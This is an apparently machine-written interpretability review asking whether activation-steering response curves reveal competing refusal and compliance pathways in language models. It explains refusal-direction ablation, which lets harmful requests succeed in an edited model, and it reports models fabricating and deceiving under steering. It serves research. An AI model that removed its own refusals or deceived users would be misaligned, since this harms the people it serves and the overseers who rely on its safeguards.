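# Steering response curves and mixed outputs as evidence of competing pathways in language models

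## Activation steering and the question asked of its response curves

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs. An experimenter chooses a direction in that state and adds it at some strength, without changing the model's weights or the user's prompt. Researchers have used the method to make chat models refuse requests they would normally answer, answer requests they would normally refuse, and act more or less deceptively. They can also raise the strength in steps and plot what happens, much as a pharmacologist plots a drug's effect against its dose.

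As steering strength increases, the refusal rate sometimes barely changes and then jumps. Steering may also affect some prompts but not others, or produce a reply that begins by helping and ends by declining. Two competing pathways, one promoting compliance and the other refusal, could explain these patterns. A single internal quantity crossing a threshold can also produce many of them, so a response curve alone may not distinguish the two explanations.

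### How a transformer generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by these probabilities. It appends that token and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so from the second round on, the model's input includes its own earlier output.

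Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer computes an update to these vectors, partly by moving information between token positions (attention) and partly by processing each position separately, and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

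All the layers pass information through this one running sum, so an experimenter can add a vector at an intermediate layer and the later layers will process it as though an earlier layer had added it.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

Experimenters usually build a steering vector from two contrasting sets of prompts. They run both sets through the model, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, average within each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a difference-of-means vector, v. Steering then adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write as h ← h + αv in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Here α is the steering coefficient, or dose, and a negative α shifts h in the opposite direction.

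In a toy model with a three-dimensional residual stream, the activations might average (2, 1, 0) over prompts the model refuses and (0, 1, 1) over prompts it answers. The steering vector is the difference between these averages, v = (2, 0, −1). If a new, harmless prompt gives h = (0.5, 3, 1), steering changes it to (1.5, 3, 0.5) at α = 0.5 and to (2.5, 3, 0) at α = 1. The middle coordinate stays at 3 because the two averages have the same value there.

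Suppose the rest of the toy model computes the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of refusing and the probability of complying) as the first coordinate, minus the third, minus 2.5. The log-odds are then −3 without steering, −1.5 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1, so equal steps in dose produce equal steps in log-odds. But the probability of refusal follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 5% to 18% to 50% at those doses, then to 82% at α = 1.5 and 95% at α = 2.

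The later layers of real models are not linear, and they rescale the residual stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as α becomes very large, this rescaling makes the output depend only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. In practice, the text usually degrades into repetition or nonsense well before α gets that large. This coherence collapse sets an upper limit on the values of α worth interpreting.

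### The refusal direction

The best-known steering vector comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the reply. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

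Adding this refusal direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers asked a steered Gemma 7B for three physical benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The steered model therefore produced a reason that fitted the request, not just a stock apology.

The same team also removed the refusal direction, using a method called directional ablation. It replaces each activation x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. This subtracts however much of the direction the activation contains, at every layer and token position. Refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions fell in all the models. Ablation has no dose in the way addition does, because the amount removed depends on the activation. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*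 that addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior, while ablation bears on whether it is necessary.

The 2024 paper's result was less clear-cut than its title suggests. After the researchers edited the direction out of Llama-2 7B's weights, harmful requests succeeded 79.9% of the time without the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) but only 22.6% with it. Later work, including *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), found more than one direction that controls refusal.

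Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few components from a large dictionary. Each component, or feature, has its own direction in the residual stream, and many features correspond to something a person can name. An experimenter can steer by adding a feature's direction, or ablate the feature by setting it to zero before reconstructing the activations. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, picked the ten features that most distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones, averaged their directions, and steered with the average. Refusal rose with steering strength, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects.

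Any steering experiment needs that last comparison, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. The standard control is a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, added in the same way. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested scenarios in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fabricated an answer. Steering against a fabrication direction turned 86% or 97% of the answers honest, depending on which prompts were used to derive the direction. Random directions at the same coefficient turned 35% of them honest. The effect of the fabrication direction is real, but disturbance alone accounts for more than a third of either figure.

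### What a dose-response curve contains

A dose-response curve plots a measured behavior against α. Its baseline is the level at α = 0, and its plateaus are the levels where it flattens out. The slope describes how fast it climbs between them. The midpoint, which pharmacologists call the EC50, is the dose at which the fitted curve stands halfway between its lower and upper plateau. A common formula for such curves is the four-parameter logistic,

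R(α) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(α − m))),

with plateaus L and U, slope k and midpoint m. The toy model above follows it with L = 0, U = 1, k = 3 and m = 1. Its baseline is 5%, not zero, because the unsteered model already sits a little way up the curve.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) fitted this formula to several models, each steered both in ordinary chat and as a tool-using agent, and the results illustrate most of the ways to misread a curve. Doses can't be compared directly across models. The chat midpoint was about 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B, which reflects the scale of each model's activations and vectors as much as its behavior. Comparing settings at a single dose can also mislead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent setting was 7% of the effect in chat at one dose and 111% at another, although the two fitted curves had nearly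 the same upper plateau. Most of the difference came from where the curves sat along the dose axis, which can't be determined from a measurement at one dose.

Not every curve ends in a plateau. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in two Qwen3 models, refusal of unsafe requests rose with the dose, peaked, and then fell almost to zero as the steering overwhelmed the model. Fitting an S-shaped curve to such a collapse can produce a spurious midpoint. Pinto identified one case where the response was near its maximum at dose 30 and near zero at dose 43, and the fit placed the "midpoint" at 37. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards collapsed outputs and then records the dose at which refusal has risen by ten percentage points, rather than fitting a whole curve.

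The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one. Experimenters use three kinds of readout:

| Readout | How an experimenter obtains it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-odds | Compare the model's probabilities for two possible next tokens, such as "Yes" and "No" | Anything that happens later in the response |
| Yes-or-no label | Have a judge model, or a search for stock phrases, classify the finished response | Small shifts in probability, and responses that do both things |
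| Graded score | Have a judge rate the response, for instance from 0 to 100 | Whether a middling score means a mild case or a mixed one |

The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of the curve. As steering strength increases evenly in the toy model, the log-odds form a straight line and the probability forms an S. If the software always picks the likelier option, the yes-or-no label for that one prompt stays at "complies" up to α = 1 and then flips. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens can gain probability while still too rare to turn up in sampled text, so a curve built from labels looks flat even though the model is changing.

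Labels also capture mixed outputs poorly, where a response contains both compliance and refusal or switches from one course to another. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a reply that apologizes and then complies would count as a refusal. Luikham's 0–100 ratings can give mixed outputs intermediate scores, but they depend on the judge. With the scores converted to yes or no at a cutoff of 50, the judge and a human agreed on 85% of 120 responses for fabrication and 82% for omission.

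### Two accounts of the same curve

On the single-gain account, steering changes one internal quantity, and that quantity alone determines the odds of each behavior. Prompts may start at different values of it, and any number of considerations may feed into it, but nothing can affect the behavior by another route. Two runs that reach the same value therefore have the same odds of refusing, however they got there.

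*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest additive account. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would endorse various statements, while varying the steering dose α and the number of examples of a given persona in the prompt. They fitted a formula that adds three terms in log-odds: a starting level, a term for the examples, and a term proportional to α. On doses held out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. Although the formula only adds terms, it also predicts sudden changes in behavior. The proportionality broke down at large doses. The researchers also fitted averages over many questions, so a good fit does not establish that each question follows the formula.

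According to the competing-pathways account, two or more processes push toward different behaviors, and the output depends on how they compete. The most demanding requirement is that the processes be separately alterable, meaning that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken each one without changing the others.

A model that only adds two considerations into one score does not have competing pathways. Suppose someone asks how to open a lock and explains that they have lost the key. The chance of burglary might add 2 to a refusal score and the innocent explanation might subtract 3, leaving −1. The model answers because the score is below zero. Although the considerations point in opposite directions, no separate mechanism produces compliance. Changing one of the inputs would be like editing the prompt, and would not reveal a competing mechanism.

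Finding two directions is not enough to show that two processes are separate. Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction weakened the refusal direction in later layers. They proposed a stricter test, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the other just as strongly expressed at every layer examined. Even two directions that pass this test may not be competing, since both could push toward refusal.

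### Why the curves suggest conflict

Competition between two pathways can seem to explain both abrupt and gradual response curves. An abrupt curve suggests that one pathway dominated until the other became stronger, while a gradual curve suggests that one was slowly gaining influence. We have reason to be suspicious of an explanation that fits both shapes so easily, and the toy model produces either shape depending on the readout.

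Differences between prompts are more suggestive of separate mechanisms. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first work to examine how steering effects vary across examples, and it found enough variation to be a major limit on the method's reliability. Prompts that start at different distances from a single threshold would divide into responders and non-responders when given the same vector at the same dose, so such a split doesn't establish that a different mechanism governs each group. Anti-steerable prompts, on which the behavior moves opposite to the intended direction, make it more tempting to infer different mechanisms.

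Responses that change course partway through come closest to showing a conflict in the text itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that when boosted SAE features pulled Llama-3.3-70B off topic, the model occasionally broke off and tried again. This happened in at most 2.7% of responses, at steering strengths that caused visible drift but left the model coherent. The retries look like one process catching another's mistake, but they could also come from the same machinery computing a different continuation once the model's off-topic words were part of its input.

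The choice between the accounts matters mostly for understanding in the case of refusal, but it has practical consequences for deception. If one quantity decides between honest and deceptive answers, then measuring and lowering it should work wherever it controls the answer. If separable processes raise the probability of honest and deceptive answers, a model could be truthful in one context and deceptive in another that looks much the same, and training that strengthened the first process might leave the second intact. Luikham's work gives some reason to worry about such partial fixes. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the directions for deception on instruction and deception without instruction had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0. That is well short of two independent pathways, but a correction fitted to instructed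 deception could miss part of the uninstructed kind.

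## What one shared control and competing pathways each predict

Steering data can distinguish one shared control from competing pathways only where the two accounts predict different results. When each account is written as a short formula, both predict most of the response curve shapes that look like conflict.

### One control, many prompts

The single-gain account gives each prompt i its own starting log-odds of refusal, b_i, and lets steering add the same amount per unit of dose to every prompt:

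log-odds of refusal = b_i + kα.

The constant k is the gain. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds into a probability, so the model refuses prompt i with probability σ(b_i + kα). That probability passes 50% at α = −b_i/k, the prompt's threshold. With k = 1 and three prompts that start at −6, −3 and 0, the refusal probabilities are:

| Dose α | Prompt with b = −6 | Prompt with b = −3 | Prompt with b = 0 | Average |
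|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.82 |

At α = 3 the average is 0.5, but two of the three prompts are close to the extremes. One has not responded to steering and the other has, and they differ only in where they started.

The gain, k, determines how abruptly the refusal rate for each prompt changes with dose. At k = 1, the rate rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 units of dose. If k and all the starting values are five times larger, the thresholds stay at 6, 3 and 0, but the same rise takes about 0.9 units. So neither a sudden switch nor a split into two groups requires a second mechanism.

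Averaging across prompts hides this abruptness. The average of the three prompts in the table takes 7.9 units to go from 10% to 90%, while each prompt alone takes 4.4. More generally, if the starting log-odds follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average is close to a sigmoid with slope k / √(1 + πs²/8). The average slope is therefore about 1 both for identical prompts with k = 1 and for prompts with s = 3 and k = 2.13, even though each prompt in the second group switches more than twice as sharply. An experimenter can't distinguish these two populations from the average curve alone.

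Under the shared-control account, steering adds the same kα to every prompt, so if the model is more likely to refuse one prompt than another without steering, it remains so at every dose. If k is positive, increasing α never makes the model less likely to refuse any prompt. A looser version lets the gain k vary between prompts, which is plausible because the later layers are nonlinear. The curves can then cross, but an anti-steerable prompt would still need a gain of the opposite sign.

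### Tolerance distributions

Toxicologists have faced the same ambiguity for decades in curves that relate deaths to dose. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, describe the two standard explanations. In the individual-tolerance model, which the usual statistical methods for such curves assume, each animal has its own threshold and dies when the damage exceeds it. In the stochastic-death model, all the animals share one threshold, and damage beyond it raises each animal's chance of dying.

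The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Opinion on the state of the art* (2018) treats these as the two extremes of a more general model, in which both varying thresholds and chance affect the outcome. Fitting the general model takes more data than a standard survival test provides. The single-gain formula is a general model of this kind, with the spread of b_i representing variation in tolerance and the sigmoid representing chance.

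Sowa and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving beetles the same insecticide dose three times, roughly a month apart. If tolerance varies, the first dose kills the most sensitive animals and later doses kill a smaller fraction of the survivors, whereas if death is random, the fraction stays about constant. Among beetles from unsprayed meadows, mortality was much higher after the first dose than after the next two. Among beetles from sprayed rapeseed fields, it was about the same after the first and second doses. Sowa and colleagues don't conclude that the field beetles died at random, because earlier spraying had probably removed the sensitive ones, and deaths look random when little variation in tolerance is left. A formal comparison of the two models was inconclusive for both groups.

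The test is easier to run on a language model, because an experimenter can run the same prompt through the same steered model repeatedly. Suppose the average refusal rate is 50% and the experimenter samples 20 responses per prompt. If thresholds vary widely and each prompt switches sharply, most prompts will produce close to 0 or 20 refusals. If the prompts are alike, most will produce around 10. This test measures how widely the thresholds vary, but either result could come from one mechanism or from two.

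### A graded average of all-or-none cells

Ferrell and Machleder (1998) found an extreme case of a misleading average in immature frog egg cells (oocytes). Swain Lab's *Positive feedback and bistability in MAP kinase pathways generates memory*, a set of lecture slides, reprints much of their paper. The hormone progesterone makes an oocyte mature, and the maturing cell activates an enzyme called MAPK. The researchers first measured MAPK activation in groups of oocytes at different hormone concentrations. The response looked gradual, with a Hill coefficient, which measures steepness, of about 1. At a value of 1, the stimulus must rise 81-fold to take the response from 10% to 90%.

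They then examined 190 treated oocytes one at a time. Every cell had either more than 90% or less than 10% of its MAPK in the active form. They calculated a Hill coefficient of at least 42 for individual cells from this distribution. At that steepness, a rise of about 11% in the hormone would take a cell from 10% to 90% active MAPK. The group curve was gradual only because the cells switched at different hormone concentrations.

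The all-or-none response came from positive feedback, not from two rival pathways. According to the Ferrell Lab's *Research* page, a protein called Mos activates MAPK, and active MAPK increases the production of Mos. This loop gives the circuit two stable states. In a model that Ferrell and colleagues published in 2009, the concentration of Mos without hormone settles at either zero or about 39 nanomolar, depending on whether it starts below or above 20. Adding hormone raises Mos production until the lower stable state disappears, and the cell jumps to the upper one.

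Researchers established this mechanism by blocking the feedback, since the curves alone did not reveal it. With the feedback blocked, injected Mos could still make oocytes mature, but the MAPK response was no longer all-or-none. The comparison with language models is limited here because a transformer computes each token in one pass through its layers. Its closest equivalent to such a loop is receiving its own text as input.

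### Adding a second pathway

The simplest competing-pathways model has two drives. For prompt i, the refusal drive is r_i + aα and the compliance drive is c_i + dα, where a and d are the effects of one unit of dose on each. If the difference between the drives sets the log-odds of refusal, then

log-odds of refusal = (r_i + aα) − (c_i + dα) = (r_i − c_i) + (a − d)α.

Substituting b_i for r_i − c_i and k for a − d turns this into the single-gain formula. The two formulas match exactly for every prompt at every dose, and therefore for any average over prompts. If an experimenter varies only α and measures only refusal, testing more prompts or spacing the doses more finely can't distinguish the two accounts.

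Different internal changes can produce the same curve. A slope of 1 could mean that steering only strengthens refusal (a = 1, d = 0), only weakens compliance (a = 0, d = −1), or strengthens both drives, refusal more than compliance (a = 3, d = 2). The rising refusal curves that Joad and colleagues measured fit all three cases, as well as a model with no separate drives.

Anti-steerable prompts alone do not settle which model is right. If the effects of steering differ between prompts, a competing-pathways model naturally predicts that refusal falls with dose wherever d_i is larger than a_i. The looser single-gain model fits the same data with a gain of k_i = a_i − d_i, but it does not explain why the gain would change sign. Such prompts therefore make the single-gain model less attractive without refuting it.

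### When one drive saturates

The two formulas part ways once a drive stops being a straight line. Suppose the dose contributes 8α/(1 + α) to the refusal drive, which rises quickly and then levels off toward 8, while the compliance drive rises by α without limit. With a starting difference of −2,

log-odds of refusal = −2 + 8α/(1 + α) − α.

Refusal now rises to a peak of 0.79 near α = 1.8 and then falls almost to zero. No single-gain model of the form b_i + kα can produce this curve. The curve looks like good evidence of competition, with one process dominating at moderate α and the other at high α.

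Coherence collapse can produce nearly the same numbers. Take one control with log-odds of refusal −2 + 3α, and let the log-odds that the output is coherent at all be 3 − 0.75α. If a judge counts a response as a refusal only when it is both coherent and a refusal, the measured rate is the product of the two probabilities:

| Dose α | Two drives, one saturating | One control, with coherence collapse |
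|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Noise in a typical experiment would easily hide the differences between the columns, but the text would differ. At α = 10, the two-drive model answers the requests coherently, whereas the other model writes nonsense. If an experimenter discards the incoherent outputs, the refusal rate still falls in the two-drive column but climbs toward 1 in the other. A rise and fall in the refusal rate is therefore evidence of competition only if it remains after incoherent outputs are discarded.

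Collapse can also distort the measured shift between settings. In Pinto's one collapsed case, the shift between chat and agent settings was +20.4 dose units when calculated from the fitted midpoints, but −3.6 when read directly from the halfway crossings. Collapse can also split scores into two groups. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that first attempts under steering tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. Two clusters like these may separate working outputs from broken ones without any competition between behaviors.

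### Rises, falls and plateaus from one steering vector

A different artifact arises when the experimenter tracks single tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive it in a simplified model. They divide the vocabulary into equal-sized, non-overlapping groups of tokens, one per concept, and assume that each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the context. Their model replaces the stack of layers with one freely adjustable vector per context and a matrix that converts that vector into token scores. They also assume perfect training, so the unsteered model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its data.

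In this setting, steering at dose α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), and the softmax then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The margin M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts used as positive examples for the steering vector, minus its average log-probability in the negative ones.

A token therefore gains probability only while its margin exceeds the average margin of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability toward high-margin tokens, so this average keeps rising, and it eventually overtakes nearly every token. Suppose a reply can open with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "Sure", with margins of 2, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 1%, 4% and 95%:

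| Dose α | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Both refusal openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

Refusal increases throughout as α grows, but the probability of "Unfortunately" rises and then falls as another way of refusing replaces it. An experimenter who plotted only "Unfortunately" would mistake that fall for a decline in refusal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, while the probability of the whole target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower values of α than tokens inside it. Where a token peaks also depends on the context, so its probability can be rising on one prompt and falling on another at the same α.

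Real transformers also normalize, or rescale, the residual stream, which this simple model leaves out. Take the toy activation from the previous section, h = (0.5, 3, 1), with steering vector v = (2, 0, −1). If a layer rescales h + αv to length one, the part that lies along v is 0.57 at α = 1, 0.81 at α = 2, 0.94 at α = 4 and 0.98 at α = 8. Doubling α from 4 to 8 hardly changes what the next layer receives, so responses flatten. A plateau that looks like a pathway reaching its limit can therefore come from rescaling instead, and it can occur at levels other than 0% or 100%.

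The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and sycophancy. To measure the concept curves, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every dose, and a judge model marked whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, except at certain layers and doses where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted, but the tokens that became most likely at high doses matched the ones with the largest margins only when the researchers steered at the final layer.

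The twelve concepts did not include refusal, and the concept curves average over prompts. The results still show that one steering vector is enough to produce an S-shaped average, tokens that rise and fall, and a plateau. The derivation does not involve pathways, so it can't rule them out.

### Sharp boundaries from adding evidence

Bigelow and colleagues derived their additive formula from a Bayesian theory. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. Steering changes the prior odds of the concept, and each example in the prompt adds evidence for it. With m for steering magnitude, N for the number of examples and λ for a discount on later examples, the formula is

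log-odds of persona-matching behavior = b + a·m + γN^(1−λ).

The discount reflects earlier findings that each additional example counts for less than the one before.

Adding effects in log-odds produces sharp boundaries because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With illustrative values of b = −6, a = 4, γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, a small increase in m from 0 to 0.5 adds 2 to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. With no examples, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02, a change that would be hard to notice. With 25 examples, it rises from 0.27 to 0.73, which reverses the usual answer. The crossover, where the log-odds equal zero, falls from 36 examples to 16.

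The main tests used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions. "Yes" matched the persona on half of them and "No" on the other half, so a general drift toward agreeing would not be mistaken for adopting the persona. The prompts contained up to 128 examples. The fitted formula predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples Llama-3.1-8B would need before persona-matching answers became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed numbers.

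The crossover result is the stronger of the two on abruptness. A smooth formula with four fitted constants located the points where behavior changes abruptly, so a sharp boundary is not evidence that the model has switched mechanisms. However, the fit covers only magnitudes between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

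The success of addition doesn't rule out competition either. Steering might strengthen a pathway that produces the persona, while examples weaken a separate one that produces the model's usual answers. Subtracting the second pathway's strength from the first's gives the same sum of terms. Bigelow and colleagues varied two things but measured only one outcome, which may not be enough to tell which pathway changed.

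### Plotting two outcomes against each other

Psychologists have long argued over whether memory, learning or reasoning depends on one process or several. The usual evidence for several is a dissociation, in which some factor affects one task but not another. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* explains that this evidence is weak because a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one underlying dimension. A single quantity can affect two tasks unequally just because one score is near its floor or ceiling.

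Donald Bamber proposed state-trace analysis in 1979, and Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, recommended it as a way around the flaws of dissociation. The experimenter measures two outcomes under every condition and plots one against the other, with one point per condition. If a single internal quantity drives both outcomes, and each outcome only ever rises or only ever falls with it, all the points must lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls, but can otherwise have any shape. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* applied the method to people's ratings of sentences. It states that when several processes are at work, the points are far more likely to fall off such a curve than to stay on it.

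The method also applies to steering. In a made-up example, suppose we measure whether a model refuses and whether its reply includes a safety warning. Refusal depends on the refusal drive minus the compliance drive, while warnings depend only on the refusal drive. Steering adds 2 to the refusal drive, and a strict system prompt subtracts 2.5 from the compliance drive.

| Condition | Refusal drive | Compliance drive | Probability of refusal | Probability of a warning |
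|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Steering | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Strict system prompt | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Steering raises both refusals and warnings, so a curve through the first two points must slope upward. The strict system prompt produces more refusals than steering does but fewer warnings. No curve that only rises can pass through all three points, so one quantity can't be responsible for both outcomes. The refusal column alone would have fit the single-gain formula.

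The second manipulation is essential because, if only the dose varies and both outcomes rise with it, the points lie on one rising curve under either account. Each outcome must also respond to the internal quantity in only one direction. Coherence collapse violates this, since refusals and warnings both disappear when the text turns to nonsense. Averaging over unlike prompts can also mislead. If a system prompt affects some prompts much more than others, the averaged points can fall off the curve even though one quantity controls every prompt. Sampling each prompt many times and plotting it separately is safer.

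Points could stay on one curve even if there were two quantities rather than one, provided every manipulation in the experiment happened to change both together. Only a different choice of manipulations could then reveal the second quantity.

A broken curve requires more than one internal quantity, but those quantities could belong to a single mechanism. *State-trace analysis* demonstrates this with simulations of a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Changing the network's learning rate was enough to produce plots with more than one curve, though it had no separate processing systems built in.

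Damage experiments have a similar weakness, because they can produce crossed deficits in a system without separate modules. Deficits are crossed when one injury impairs task A more than task B and another does the reverse. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes that Plaut and Shallice showed this in 1993 with graded damage to a neural network. Neuropsychologists have often inferred separate modules from crossed deficits, but the pattern isn't enough to establish them, including when it comes from ablating parts of a language model.

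The table below shows what each account predicts for these patterns and for others seen in steering experiments. "Single gain" means the strict version of the shared-control account, in which every prompt has the same positive gain.

| Pattern | Single gain | Competing pathways | Commonest artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rises in an S shape | Expected | Expected | Averaging hides sharper changes in individual prompts |
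| Refusal jumps over a narrow range of doses | Expected if the gain is high | Expected if one drive overtakes the other quickly | Greedy decoding or yes-or-no labels |
| Prompts split into two groups at one dose | Expected from different starting points; prompts keep their order | Expected; prompts may change order | Some outputs have become incoherent |
| Refusal rises, then falls | Not expected while outputs are coherent | Expected if one drive saturates and the other keeps growing | Coherence collapse, or tracking a single token |
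| A prompt moves the wrong way | Not expected | Expected where steering strengthens compliance more than refusal | Sampling noise, especially with few responses per prompt |
| One response both complies and refuses | Possible, because the odds change as the text grows | Expected if the stronger drive changes partway | A judge that matches stock phrases |
| The effect outlasts the steering | Possible, because steered text remains in the input | Possible, for the same reason or because a pathway stays active | Stored activations from the steered tokens |
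| Two outcomes leave a single monotone curve | Ruled out if each outcome moves in one direction with the control | Expected if manipulations affect the drives in different proportions | Averaging over prompts that respond differently |
| Two ablations produce crossed deficits | Not expected | Expected if each ablation hits a different pathway | Uneven damage to one shared network |

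## Average refusal rates as steering strength rises

Both accounts predict that average refusal rises in an S shape as steering strength increases, so a single curve does little to distinguish them. Comparing curves is more informative. A shared control looks more likely if vectors built from very different kinds of refusal all produce the same curve. But if removing those vectors affects some kinds of refusal and spares others, more than one direction inside the model must contribute to refusing.

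### Eleven directions and one trade-off

Joad and colleagues made the broadest such comparison, using 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance from four benchmarks. Six involve safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover things the model can't do, such as requests that treat it as a person with a body, and two cover requests that are incomplete or impossible to settle. The eleventh comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

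Each category's steering vector was built from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. Vectors from different samples of the same category were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Between categories, the similarity on Gemma-2-9B was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The vectors for hate speech and for help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

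The researchers then steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts: 50 harmful prompts that the unsteered model had refused, 50 harmful prompts it had answered, 50 benign prompts it had refused, and 50 benign prompts it had answered. Refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal of benign ones should therefore both start at 50%, with room to rise or fall.

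At the highest steering strength tested, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the benign ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly along most directions. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, with which Llama refused only 65% of harmful prompts and Qwen only 50%. Joad and colleagues call steering a shared one-dimensional control knob because increasing its strength makes the model refuse more harmful and benign prompts, while the choice of direction mostly affects how it words the refusal.

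Refusal rates near 100% are weak evidence for a shared knob, since any vector strong enough to make a model refuse everything will end up there. The lower doses are a better test. These are some of the over-refusal rates from the sweep on Gemma:

| Direction | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
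| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

At α = 30, the rates run from 38% to 82%. The paper's appendix notes this range and describes the curves as differing at moderate strength and converging to near-identical results at high strength.

Directions with different response curves can still act through one control if some need a higher steering strength to have the same effect. To check for this, we can ignore strength and compare over-refusal directly with refusal of harmful prompts, as in state-trace analysis. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced 66% over-refusal and 100% refusal of harmful prompts at α = 60. The direction for help with crimes produced 66% and 98% at α = 30. These nearly equal results at different strengths are what we would expect from a shared control. But this is a weak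 test, because Gemma refused at least 89% of harmful prompts at every strength in the sweep, which left little room for the directions to differ on that outcome.

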